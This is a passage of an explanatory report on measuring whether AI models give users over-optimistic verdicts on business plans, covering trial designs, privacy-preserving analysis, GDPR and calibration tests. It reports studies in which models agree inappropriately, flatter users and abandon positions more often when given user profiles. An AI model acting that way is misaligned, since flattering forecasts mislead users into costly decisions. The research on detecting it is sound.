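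### Varying the advice at random

An experiment could separate the accuracy of a verdict from its influence. When someone asks about a plan, the assistant would first record its estimate of the chance of success. A random draw would then decide whether the user gets a sober answer or an encouraging one. Because the draw is random, the two groups would have equally good plans on average, and any difference beyond chance in what the users did next would come from the answers.

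Suppose that 1,000 users receive each kind of answer, with these invented results:

| | Sober answer | Encouraging answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success that users took from it, if they went ahead | 25% | 60% |
| Users who started | 400 | 600 |
| Users who succeeded | 100 | 132 |
| Success rate among those who started | 25% | 22% |

The encouraging answer over-predicts success by 38 points. It also led 200 more people to start companies, of whom the equivalent of 32 succeeded and 168 failed. Whether that was worth it depends on how much people gain from success and lose from failure. A simple comparison of verdicts with outcomes would have shown the 38-point gap but not the 200 extra companies.

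Among people who started companies, the success rate is 3 points lower in the encouraged group. Encouragement may have led people with weaker plans to start, or it may have made founders careless. To tell these apart, researchers could run a second experiment with people who have already started, since encouragement can then affect only how they run their companies.

A reliable answer would require a larger experiment than this one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 100 and 132 successes per 1,000 users, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group. If half of them could not be reached later, the researchers would need to start with twice as many.

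The two answers would also have to differ in the prospects they convey, because making one warmer may do little. When Cheng and colleagues made the delivery of a chatbot's replies more neutral but kept the content the same, their results did not change.

Researchers have run randomized trials with real users. The MIT Media Lab had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks to test, among other things, how the model's personality affected their loneliness and dependence on it. An ethics board approved the trial. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. Both trials took weeks and relied on people's reports of how they felt. A trial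 with business plans would take years, and some participants could lose a lot of money.

The main ethical objection is that researchers who think Dana's chance is 25% would be giving Dana an answer that conveys 60%, and Dana might give up a salary because of it. In Anthropic's sample, 80% of the financial questions were high-stakes, according to ThePrint. Asking for consent doesn't fully solve the problem. If participants know that their encouragement may have come from a random draw, they will discount it, and the experiment will no longer measure how people respond to ordinary advice.

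Researchers could compare the answer users already get with one that adds the base rate, so that nobody receives a rosier answer than they would have without the study. A critic could still object that this leaves half the participants with advice the researchers suspect is too optimistic. Without a study, though, everyone gets that advice, and developers change the tone of their assistants for millions of people at once without checking what happens to those people's plans.

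Those changes offer another way to collect evidence. People who ask about a plan in the week before an update are probably much like those who ask in the week after, so a difference in their later results would suggest that the update had an effect. METR used a similar comparison in its study of Claude's programming tool, which sampled a period that included a new model's release. An update usually changes several things, so the comparison would show the effect of the whole update, not just the change in tone. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would be a natural first case because OpenAI reversed it within days. By December 2026, the plans that people described to ChatGPT that week were more than a year and a half old.

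## What privacy protection allows and prevents

An assistant's provider can count encouraging assessments without recording who received them. It can sort 10,000 conversations about business plans, record that 6,000 contain strong praise, and delete everything else. But to check whether the praise was warranted, someone has to know that the user who asked about scheduling software is the same person whose company closed eighteen months later. The provider would have to keep a name, email address or other identifier until the plan had succeeded or failed, then use it to look into that person's later life. Most privacy tools are designed to prevent conversations from being linked to people in this way.

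### Counting verdicts without reading conversations

The best-documented tool for counting is Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and summarizes, for example, what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, which are close together if the summaries have similar meanings, and groups neighbouring ones into clusters.
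3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Dana's message might become the summary "user asks whether to leave a job to start a software business" and be grouped with a few hundred similar ones. If only three people had asked about software for vets, their cluster would be too small to keep.

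Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it put 94% in the right category. They also checked 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters, even though they counted a detail that pointed to a 15-person business as private. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so counting verdicts would be affordable.

However, Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues explain that such guarantees are difficult to apply to free text, so they combine several imperfect safeguards, most of which depend on a model following its instructions.

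*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much private information cluster descriptions can leak. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted "canaries" in many of them. These were details that would be easy to spot in published text, such as fake email addresses and phone numbers. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained canaries, and described each cluster by quoting typical messages. Canaries appeared in 50 of those 52 descriptions (96.2%), although only 51 of the 1,835 planted copies leaked.

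Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and ran a filter that removed anything resembling contact details or a canary. No canaries leaked. Published clusters fell from 54 to 32, but those 32 still contained 93% of the planted copies, so the lost clusters must have been small.

Neither result transfers directly to Clio. The 96% leak rate came from quoting users, whereas Clio rewrites what they said. The perfect score came from a filter that Mehta designed to recognize the canaries. As Mehta acknowledges, such a filter misses people who can be recognized from a description, such as "a payroll manager who sells scheduling software to vets", which contains no contact details but may fit only one person.

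### What anonymized conversations still reveal

Deleting what people say about themselves can still leave details that a reader can infer. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that a model had flagged for stating the user's age, gender or similar facts outright. They then had an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, guess each user's details from the remaining messages.

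The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model could work out a user's country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of their messages.

Some inferences were easy, since Portuguese messages point to Brazil, but the model also relied on stereotypes. It mistook about half of the women for men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and it put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. Country and gender alone don't identify anyone. But a business plan narrows the possibilities much further than gender does, and anyone can look up companies in a public register. An auditor therefore can't treat conversations about plans as anonymous just because the names have been removed.

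### Differential privacy and its cost

Totals can reveal private facts too. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the report leaves out the last category because it is too small, readers can work out that one user was highly frustrated. Or suppose an auditor reports 40 successes among 200 users, then 39 among 199 after Dana withdraws. Anyone who knows that Dana withdrew can tell that Dana's company succeeded.

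Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to published results. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let M be a procedure that turns data into published results, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in only one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

P(M(D) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in E).

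A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With an ε of 1, Dana's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Dana's company had succeeded could raise that to at most 73% after seeing the results, even if they knew what had happened to everyone else.

Suppose an auditor wants to publish the success rate of a group whose size, n, is public. Changing Dana's outcome changes the number of successes by at most one. The auditor can therefore add a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which becomes less likely by a factor of e^ε with each step of one away from zero. That satisfies the definition. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.41/ε successes, so for the success rate it is

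1.41 / (n × ε).

The success rate also varies by chance. If 20% of plans succeed independently, its standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n). The table compares the two, in percentage points:

| Users in the group | Sampling error | Noise for one question, ε = 1 | Noise for each of ten questions that share ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 | 7.1 | 71 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
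| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

For one question about 200 users, adding noise to protect privacy raises the combined error only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.9. For 20 users, the error rises from 8.9 points to 11.4. The noise is larger than the sampling error only in groups of fewer than about 12.5/ε² people, which is 13 people when ε is 1 and 1,250 when ε is 0.1.

The last column matters because every published answer reveals a little more. If an auditor answers ten questions about the same people with an ε of 1 each, the total is 10, and Dana's record could make some combination of answers 22,000 times as likely. To keep the total at 1, the auditor has to give each question an ε of 0.1, which makes the noise ten times larger. Once the auditor has used up this total, called the privacy budget, any further answer about those users weakens the guarantee.

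Privacy loss doesn't add up across questions about separate groups of users. If each user heard only one kind of verdict, the auditor can publish a success rate for every kind, and so a whole calibration curve, with no more privacy loss than from a single question. Breaking the same users down again by industry, and then by experience, adds to the loss each time.

An audit of average encouragement can therefore use strong privacy protection. With 10,000 users, even an ε of 0.1 would add only 0.14 points of noise, which is trivial compared with the 35-point gap in the main example. Dana would learn much less. If an auditor had 30 users with veterinary-software companies and used an ε of 0.1 for their success rate, the noise would be 47 points, and it would be larger still for the smaller groups that personalization makes relevant.

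### Urania

Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania, which *SHIP* (2026) describes as a differentially private version of Clio. Urania adds noise when it forms clusters and again when it counts the conversations in each, and it skips clusters that look too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each cluster's description from the most common keywords alone. The model writing the description is not given the conversations, so it can't repeat private messages from them.

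Protection reduced the detail considerably. In a test on public chats, Liu and colleagues compared Urania's descriptions with those of a simplified Clio. Urania captured 91% of the topics without noise, 72% with the weakest protection and 8% with the strongest, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The total privacy loss, ε, was about 17 at the weakest setting and 5 at the strongest. Even 5 is a loose guarantee, since one conversation could still make a result up to 148 times as likely.

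Most of that loss came from having to discover the topics. An auditor of encouragement already knows what to count, and fixed questions need far less of the budget. Google included such questions when it later used Urania. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses …?*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people had asked Gemini to create or edit images. They grouped the conversations into roughly 800 clusters and also had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about the conversations, such as whether the user wanted to change the lighting. The question "Did the assistant call the plan promising?" would work in the same way.

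All the published statistics together had an ε of at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make a result at most about 4% more likely. Large clusters helped. They averaged about 2,500 conversations, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues dropped any with fewer than 50. They also selected the conversations at random. Outsiders can't tell whether a given conversation was in the sample, so less noise gives the same guarantee. An audit that recruits volunteers loses some of this advantage, because people may tell others that they took part.

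Both papers protect single conversations rather than people. If Dana had forty conversations about the scheduling software, an ε of 0.04 per conversation would become 1.6 for all forty, and together they could make a result almost five times as likely. Liu and colleagues list protection for all of a user's conversations as an open problem. An outcome audit could avoid this problem by using one record per person.

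### Joining a conversation to an outcome

Noise protects the results an auditor publishes, but the auditor must first match verdicts with outcomes, and Clio was not made for that step. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, it extracts only general patterns and leaves out private details. The closure of Dana's company is a private detail, so Clio would leave it out.

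The simplest way to join the data is to recruit a panel of users who consent to donate their chat histories, as Zaman and Garimella's participants did, and to answer questions over several years about their plans. Anthropic already tells participants in its AI-led interviews that it may compare their answers across interviews.

Providers can also track users over time with their own data. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tracked 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months, using anonymized identifiers and reporting results only for groups of more than 200. However, their data covered conversations, which usually wouldn't show whether a user's company had closed.

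A data clean room lets researchers analyze outside data without receiving a copy. For OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, an outside vendor held data on users' jobs and demographics, and researchers could run only approved queries that returned totals, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that the vendor released results only for groups of at least 100 users. For an audit, the vendor could match the chance of success that the assistant's encouragement implied for each user with data from a company register. If 20% of users succeeded, a group of 100 would give a standard error of about 4 percentage points, small enough to reveal a large gap between implied and actual success rates. But even with a minimum group size, someone could infer one user's data by subtracting the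 totals for two overlapping groups, so the vendor would have to limit overlapping queries or add noise to the results.

Private record linkage lets two organizations count the people who appear on both their lists without revealing the lists to each other. The provider has the email addresses of people who asked about a business, and the register has those of people whose companies are still trading. Both convert each address into a code, using the same formula and secret key, and send only the codes to a third party, which counts the matches. If there were no key, anyone with the codes could convert a long list of known addresses and look for matches. This simple version misses people who used different addresses, so the count needs the same correction as any imperfect matching.

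Checking the average doesn't require linking any user's verdict to that user's outcome. The provider reports the mean probability of success implied by its verdicts, and the third party reports the share of those users who succeeded. In the main example, these figures are 55% and 20%. If the provider also reports that 6,000 users received verdicts implying a 70% chance of success, then at most 33% of that group succeeded, because only 2,000 users succeeded overall.

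To find the group's actual success rate, the third party has to know which verdict the person behind each code received. Separate totals don't show this, and *SHIP* points out that earlier work on differential privacy mostly treats each attribute separately. Linking codes to verdicts would make the third party's file more sensitive, although it still wouldn't know whose codes they were.

### What European law requires

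In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. Article 5 sets out the principle of purpose limitation, which requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Dana wrote to the assistant for advice, and looking up Dana's company two years later serves a different purpose.

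Article 5 of the GDPR treats later use of data for research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose if it meets the safeguards in Article 89. One safeguard is that researchers must use data that no longer identifies people whenever that is enough for their purpose. An auditor could therefore justify keeping identifiers until the matching is finished, but would find it hard to justify keeping them afterwards.

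The auditor also needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is one of six, and another is an organization's legitimate interests, so the auditor doesn't always need consent. If the auditor does rely on consent, Article 4 requires it to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A line in the terms of service about "improving our products" would hardly cover checking whether Dana's company had closed. Article 9 sets stricter rules for data about health, religion and political opinions, which people may mention when they explain why they want to change careers.

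Article 7 of the GDPR lets people withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Some people will withdraw during a five-year audit. If those whose companies failed are more likely to do so, the assistant will look better calibrated than it was.

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted draft guidelines on the subject on 7 July 2026. They update guidance from 2014, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) propose three criteria, which Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger’s data* (2026) explains as follows:

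- no record isolation: no combination of details in the data is unique to one person
- no linkage: nobody can connect a record to other data about the same person
- no inference: nobody can deduce specific and meaningful personal information about an individual.

Data that passes all three tests counts as anonymous; if it fails any of them, it needs further analysis. A published success rate for 2,000 users, with suitable noise, should pass. The file used to calculate that rate fails the linkage test for whoever creates it, because it is meant to connect Dana's conversation with Dana's company. Lewis Silkin notes that the same data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, so a third party that holds only codes may be in a different legal position from the provider that holds the key to them.

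### Whether outsiders should have access

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* argues for letting outside researchers study usage data. A handful of companies hold this data, and the analyses they publish often address questions the companies chose themselves. A provider auditing its own assistant's encouragement would also have a conflict of interest.

Public data is a poor substitute. Hicke and Tomlinson compared Copilot users with those in WildChat, a public collection of chats, and found that WildChat has an unusually large number of heavy, skilled users. An auditor who measured encouragement in WildChat might learn little about what an assistant tells someone like Dana.

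In its 2026 pilot with three research groups, Anthropic kept the right to review results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that could help people misuse Claude. The researchers were otherwise free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study and told the researchers why. Outsiders who see only the remaining clusters have to trust those decisions. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive, which limits how many auditors it could serve.

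Privacy researchers disagree with Anthropic about the risk. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the published clusters, but they could not. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed in tests on a local copy of Clio that its layered safeguards can fail. They argue that giving more outsiders access increases the danger and that only formal guarantees will be enough. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical, and plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

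That dispute is mainly about written descriptions of clusters, which an audit of encouragement doesn't have to publish. The audit needs a few counts for each verdict, which differential privacy can protect. The linked file is a greater danger. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, their method protects published results but doesn't remove the risks of collecting the data in one place. An outside auditor could reduce those risks by writing the questions and leaving the file with an independent vendor.

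Some auditors would still need to read conversations to measure the classifier's errors and catch badly worded questions. In the pilot, Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading results. A few hundred conversations from users who agreed to let an auditor read them would be enough for a rough check.

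## How personalization changes the test

The main example treats 10,000 users as one group and compares their average forecast, 55%, with their success rate, 20%. But an assistant with memory may know that one user has run two companies and that another has three months of savings. Its developer could object that it should tell different people different things, so an average over all of them proves nothing.

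An assistant should give founders with different levels of experience different forecasts. But if the forecasts are correct, their average across all founders must equal the overall success rate. An assistant that starts from that rate and raises its forecast for experienced founders should therefore lower its forecast for the rest.

This also lets the auditor check the forecasts without knowing outcomes, by putting the same users' questions to the assistant with memory on and then off. If both sets of forecasts are calibrated, their averages are equal. If the average is 35% without memory and 42% with it, at least one of them is wrong by 3.5 points or more. A lower average with memory on could be an improvement, because memory may contain facts the pitch left out, such as the nine clinics that never replied to Dana.

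### What survives of the objection

The developer can still argue that the users are unusual. The assistant's memory helps settle this, because it gives the provider a better idea of how many of them have run a company before.

However, much of what an assistant remembers is what users have said about themselves. Take the invented founders from earlier, who succeed 35% of the time if they are experienced and 12% if they are not. Suppose that 30% of the askers are experienced but 60% say they are, including all those who really are. An assistant that believes everyone will give an average forecast of

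0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 12% = 25.8%,

while the true success rate is 18.9%. The assistant knows only that a user claims experience, and half of these claims are false, so the right forecast for these users is 23.5%. Using that figure brings the average back to 18.9%.

Users may also mean different things by success. Suppose 500 of 1,000 users want a company that is still open in five years, 300 want one that replaces their salary, and 200 want to sell theirs for a large sum. If 50% of the first group, 20% of the second and 2% of the third get what they want, there are 314 successes, and the average forecast should be 31.4%. The auditor has to record each user's aim when the assistant gives its verdict, because a founder who hoped to replace a salary may later count survival as a success.

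### Good and bad reasons for a different verdict

A fact about a user justifies a different forecast if similar plans succeed more or less often for people who share it. Industry experience is one such fact. In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined American administrative data on firms, workers and owners, and found that experience in the industry predicts much higher rates of success. They also found that founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of new ventures were 45 on average when they started, so an assistant shouldn't favor a plan because the user is 22.

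Savings can affect both the forecast and the recommendation. A company with enough savings to cover a year of expenses may survive a slow start, and its owner can better afford to lose the money. The local market matters too, and the assistant's memory may include where the user lives.

It also matters whether the user is keeping a job. In *Should I Quit My Day Job?*, Raffiee and Feng (2014) studied people who start a business while still employed. According to *Wait for It*, an article in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's alumni magazine, *On Wisconsin*, founders who wait to quit until the business shows clear potential are 33% less likely to fail than those who quit at once. If half of those who quit at once fail, about a third of those who wait would. The difference may partly reflect that people with weak businesses never reach the point of quitting. Still, an assistant that remembers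 that Dana is keeping the payroll job for now has a reason to be more hopeful.

A user's mood, stated hopes and wish for praise are poor reasons for an assistant to change its estimate of their chances of success. If Dana is trying to sell software to clinics and writes "I really need this to work", the assistant might answer more gently, but the clinics are no more likely to buy the software.

A user's feelings may carry some information, though. Raffiee and Feng found that people were more likely to start a business alongside a job if they disliked risk and had a low opinion of themselves. If starting that way improves a business's chance of survival, self-doubt could be a faint sign of better prospects, and an assistant that gave its highest forecasts to the most confident users would be ranking them in the wrong order.

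### Swap tests

An auditor can test how an assistant uses a fact about the user by asking about the same plan twice and changing only that fact. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) describes such a design for advice. It keeps the task the same and places one of eight descriptions before it. Each describes the user as younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant.

An audit of encouragement also needs success rates. Let v₁ and v₀ be the implied probabilities with and without the fact, and let s₁ and s₀ be the matching success rates. The assistant's over-reaction to the fact is

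(v₁ − v₀) − (s₁ − s₀).

Here are some invented results, in percentage points:

| What the auditor adds about the user | Change in verdict | Change in success rate | Over-reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years in the industry | +20 | +12 | +8 |
| A year's savings | +3 | +6 | −3 |
| "I've dreamed of this for years" | +9 | 0 | +9 |

The assistant is right to respond to experience, but it gives experience too much weight and savings too little. It shouldn't have responded to the dream at all.

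The success rates being compared have to be for similar plans. In the invented example, experienced founders succeed 23 percentage points more often than others, but they may also choose better plans. If better plans account for 11 of those points, a founder's experience should change the assistant's verdict on the same plan by only 12 points. Published statistics rarely make it possible to separate the two effects.

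A swap test also can't detect general over-prediction, because the excess cancels out when one answer is subtracted from the other. If the right chances are 32% with experience and 20% without, an assistant that answers 70% and 58% gets a perfect result, since both differences are 12 points.

Models may also change their answers for no good reason when a question is reworded. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 919 medical questions. Switching the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the model's answers, and paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, though the gender result alone would look like bias.

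Yang and colleagues compare each swap of a personal detail, such as gender, with a harmless paraphrase that changes about as much of the text. With this comparison, most of the effects of gender and writing style in an earlier medical study disappeared, and only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method still found a clear gender bias when a model inferred people's occupations from their biographies. The method can show that a model responds to a personal detail, but not whether the response is appropriate.

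They also found that probabilities reveal much more than counts of changed answers. A fall from 95% to 85% leaves a yes-or-no answer unchanged, so an auditor who sorted verdicts into "encouraging" and "discouraging" would miss the fall.

### What happens when a model gets a user's profile

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations to test whether memory makes models more sycophantic, as OpenAI had seen in some cases with GPT-4o. Thirty-eight students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts. The Reddit community had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't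 suggest the user had done anything wrong.

The models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short memory profile distilled from that history. The last two columns show the change from the first, in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With conversation history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
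| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Adding a memory profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure from 30% to roughly 75%. The profiles pushed the answers strongly in one direction, even though details about 38 different people might be expected to make some look more at fault and others less.

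The information in the profiles doesn't seem to explain the increase. The students' gender and politics made no significant difference, nor did how well the model understood their personality in the two models where researchers measured this. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information in it. Even unrelated conversations raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. However, the questions were about blame, so the experiment doesn't show how much a profile would raise a forecast for a business.

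Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment at Meta with invented users, reported in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree. Each message combined one of five subjects (such as facts, morals or the user's abilities), one of seven kinds of pressure (such as flattery or persistence), one of two levels of stakes, and one of three levels of openness to disagreement. Each of the 210 combinations had about 16 messages. The researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with a claim that called for correction or qualification.

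Fourteen models answered the messages under 13 conditions. These are the average changes from answering without any context:

| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| A profile of the user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long conversation involving a user, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
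| A profile of someone else | Little change |
| A long technical conversation alone | −1.45 |

Including the user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. On average, the increase was almost the same whether the stakes were high or medium.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on how much a profile unrelated to the question matters. Jain and colleagues found large effects from the profiles of students who had not been in the conflicts they supposedly asked about, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a stranger's profile had very little effect. The instruction to personalize or the different questions could explain this.

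Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that models given no user profile agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who signalled that they didn't want disagreement, compared with 14.0% for the users most open to it. The messages differed in other ways too, so the gap may not come only from users' openness to disagreement. But a user's reluctance to hear criticism doesn't make their claim any truer. Because the researchers wrote the messages to provoke agreement, the percentages don't show how often models agree inappropriately in ordinary use, and developers have since replaced many of these models.

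Personalization can also make a model more critical of the user's assumptions, even as its tone becomes warmer. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models 250 requests for personal advice, with and without a description of an invented user. A judging model rated the personalized answer as more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs, but as more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8%.

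In debates, the personalized answer was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of pairs. Over ten rounds of argument, a model also abandoned its position more often when its opponent argued from personal experience. An assistant with memory might therefore question Dana's plan closely at first, then back down when Dana cites years of doing payroll.

### Whether one verdict can be right

Even experts often disagree about how good a business idea is, which makes it hard to say how an assistant should have responded to one. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas that language models had generated from patents. The experts rated six qualities, including technical validity, the need for the product and market size. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect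 agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), ranged from −0.28 to 0.48 depending on the quality and the field, and was often close to zero.

Hirota and colleagues report that the experts agreed more about which ideas belonged in the better half. But the overlap score behind this finding doesn't subtract chance agreement, so two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would still score about a third.

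Individual experts were more consistent with themselves than with each other. A model that had seen an expert's past scores generally predicted that expert's choices better than a model that had seen other experts' scores. For technical validity, the overlap between the model's top-rated half and the expert's was 0.71 with the expert's own scores, up from 0.59 with other experts' scores.

Whether Dana's company has a paying customer in two years doesn't depend on anyone's standards, so an assistant shouldn't judge the plan's chances by Dana's own. Using each user's standards could make sense for a quality such as innovativeness, where people want different things.

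Even for a clearly defined outcome, a forecaster who knows only that Dana is starting a company might say 20%, while another who has seen Dana's order book might say 60%, and both could be well calibrated. This makes it hard to show that any single estimate is wrong, but a forecaster whose estimates don't match the actual success rate on average is still miscalibrated.

### When errors cancel between groups

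A correct average can still hide mistakes that personalization makes more likely. Suppose that half of 10,000 users are confident and half are cautious, and that 20% of each group succeed. An assistant that responds to confidence tells most of the confident users they have a 30% chance and most of the cautious ones 10%:

| Users | Stated chance | Number | Expected successes | Observed successes | Observed rate |
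|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 30% | 4,000 | 1,200 | 960 | 24% |
| Cautious | 30% | 1,000 | 300 | 540 | 54% |
| Confident | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 4% |
| Cautious | 10% | 4,000 | 400 | 460 | 11.5% |

The forecasts add up to 2,000 successes, and 2,000 users succeeded. The calibration curve is perfect too, since 1,500 of the 5,000 users given a 30% forecast succeeded, as did 500 of the 5,000 given a 10% forecast. But the forecasts averaged 26% for confident users and 14% for cautious ones, even though both groups succeeded 20% of the time. A cautious user who would leave a job only for a plan with at least a 40% chance of success would have turned down one with a 54% chance.

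Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list. For each group S and each stated chance v,

| v − success rate among members of S who heard v | ≤ α,

where α is the largest error allowed. (The full definition permits a few exceptions for very small sets.) The groups can overlap, so one list might include first-time founders, people over 50, and first-time founders over 50.

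Their method looks for a group of users and a stated chance where the forecast is too far from the observed success rate, corrects those forecasts, and repeats until it finds no more. In the example, it would replace the four stated chances with the observed rates. Of the users originally told 30%, cautious ones would then hear 54% and confident ones 24%. This difference corrects the assistant's original bias, although it may look like a new one. The assistant had lowered its estimates for cautious users, so those who still heard 30% must have had unusually strong plans.

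The correction would also improve the Brier score, from 0.150 to 0.142. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that making any forecaster multicalibrated reduces its accuracy very little at worst.

It does need more data. Their method needs a number of past cases that grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Squaring the number of groups only doubles the data needed. Halving the smallest group's share multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the allowed error multiplies it by 45.

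Later methods need less data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures error in a way that counts errors in small groups for less. It proves that when the number of groups can grow as the allowed error α shrinks, the data must grow roughly with the cube of 1/α, compared with the square for ordinary calibration. Halving the allowed error then takes about eight times as much data instead of four.

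Those results concern building a forecaster that will work for new users. An auditor who only wants to check an existing assistant can use the earlier sample-size formula. The table assumes forecasts near 20%, independent outcomes and attributes that split users evenly. It gives the users needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap in any particular group, with a stricter threshold as the number of groups rises so that false alarms stay rare:

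| Yes-or-no attributes | Users needed to check each attribute separately | Groups if all attributes are combined | Users needed to check every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,550 | 8 | 6,500 |
| 5 | 1,700 | 32 | 33,000 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 1,024 | 1.6 million |

Checking attributes separately takes fewer users than checking combinations, because each user can be counted once for every attribute. When attributes are combined, each user falls into only one group, and every new attribute doubles the number of groups. The auditor also has to know each user's attributes. A provider might have a record of which users are first-time founders, but it would need a classifier to decide which ones sound confident.

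### When every user is a group of one

An assistant with a long memory never has quite the same information about any two people. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that protecting every possible subgroup would require essentially perfect predictions. The noise added to protect privacy would also obscure the results for very small groups.

An auditor can still test whether the differences between verdicts reflect real information. Let p be the stated chance and b the success rate. If the forecasts are calibrated, the average forecast among users who succeed is the mean of p² divided by b. Working out the same average for users who fail and subtracting it gives

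difference = variance of p / (b × (1 − b)).

The more an assistant's forecasts vary between users, the better they have to separate successes from failures. Suppose that 20% of users succeed, and that memory leads the assistant to give 2,000 users a 60% chance of success and the other 8,000 a 10% chance. The variance of these forecasts is 0.04. Dividing it by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 gives 0.25, so the users who succeed should have heard forecasts 25 percentage points higher on average than those who fail. If the assistant had instead based the forecasts on users' moods, and mood were unrelated to success, the average forecast would still be right, but the difference would be about zero. This check pools all the users, so it works even if no two of them are alike.

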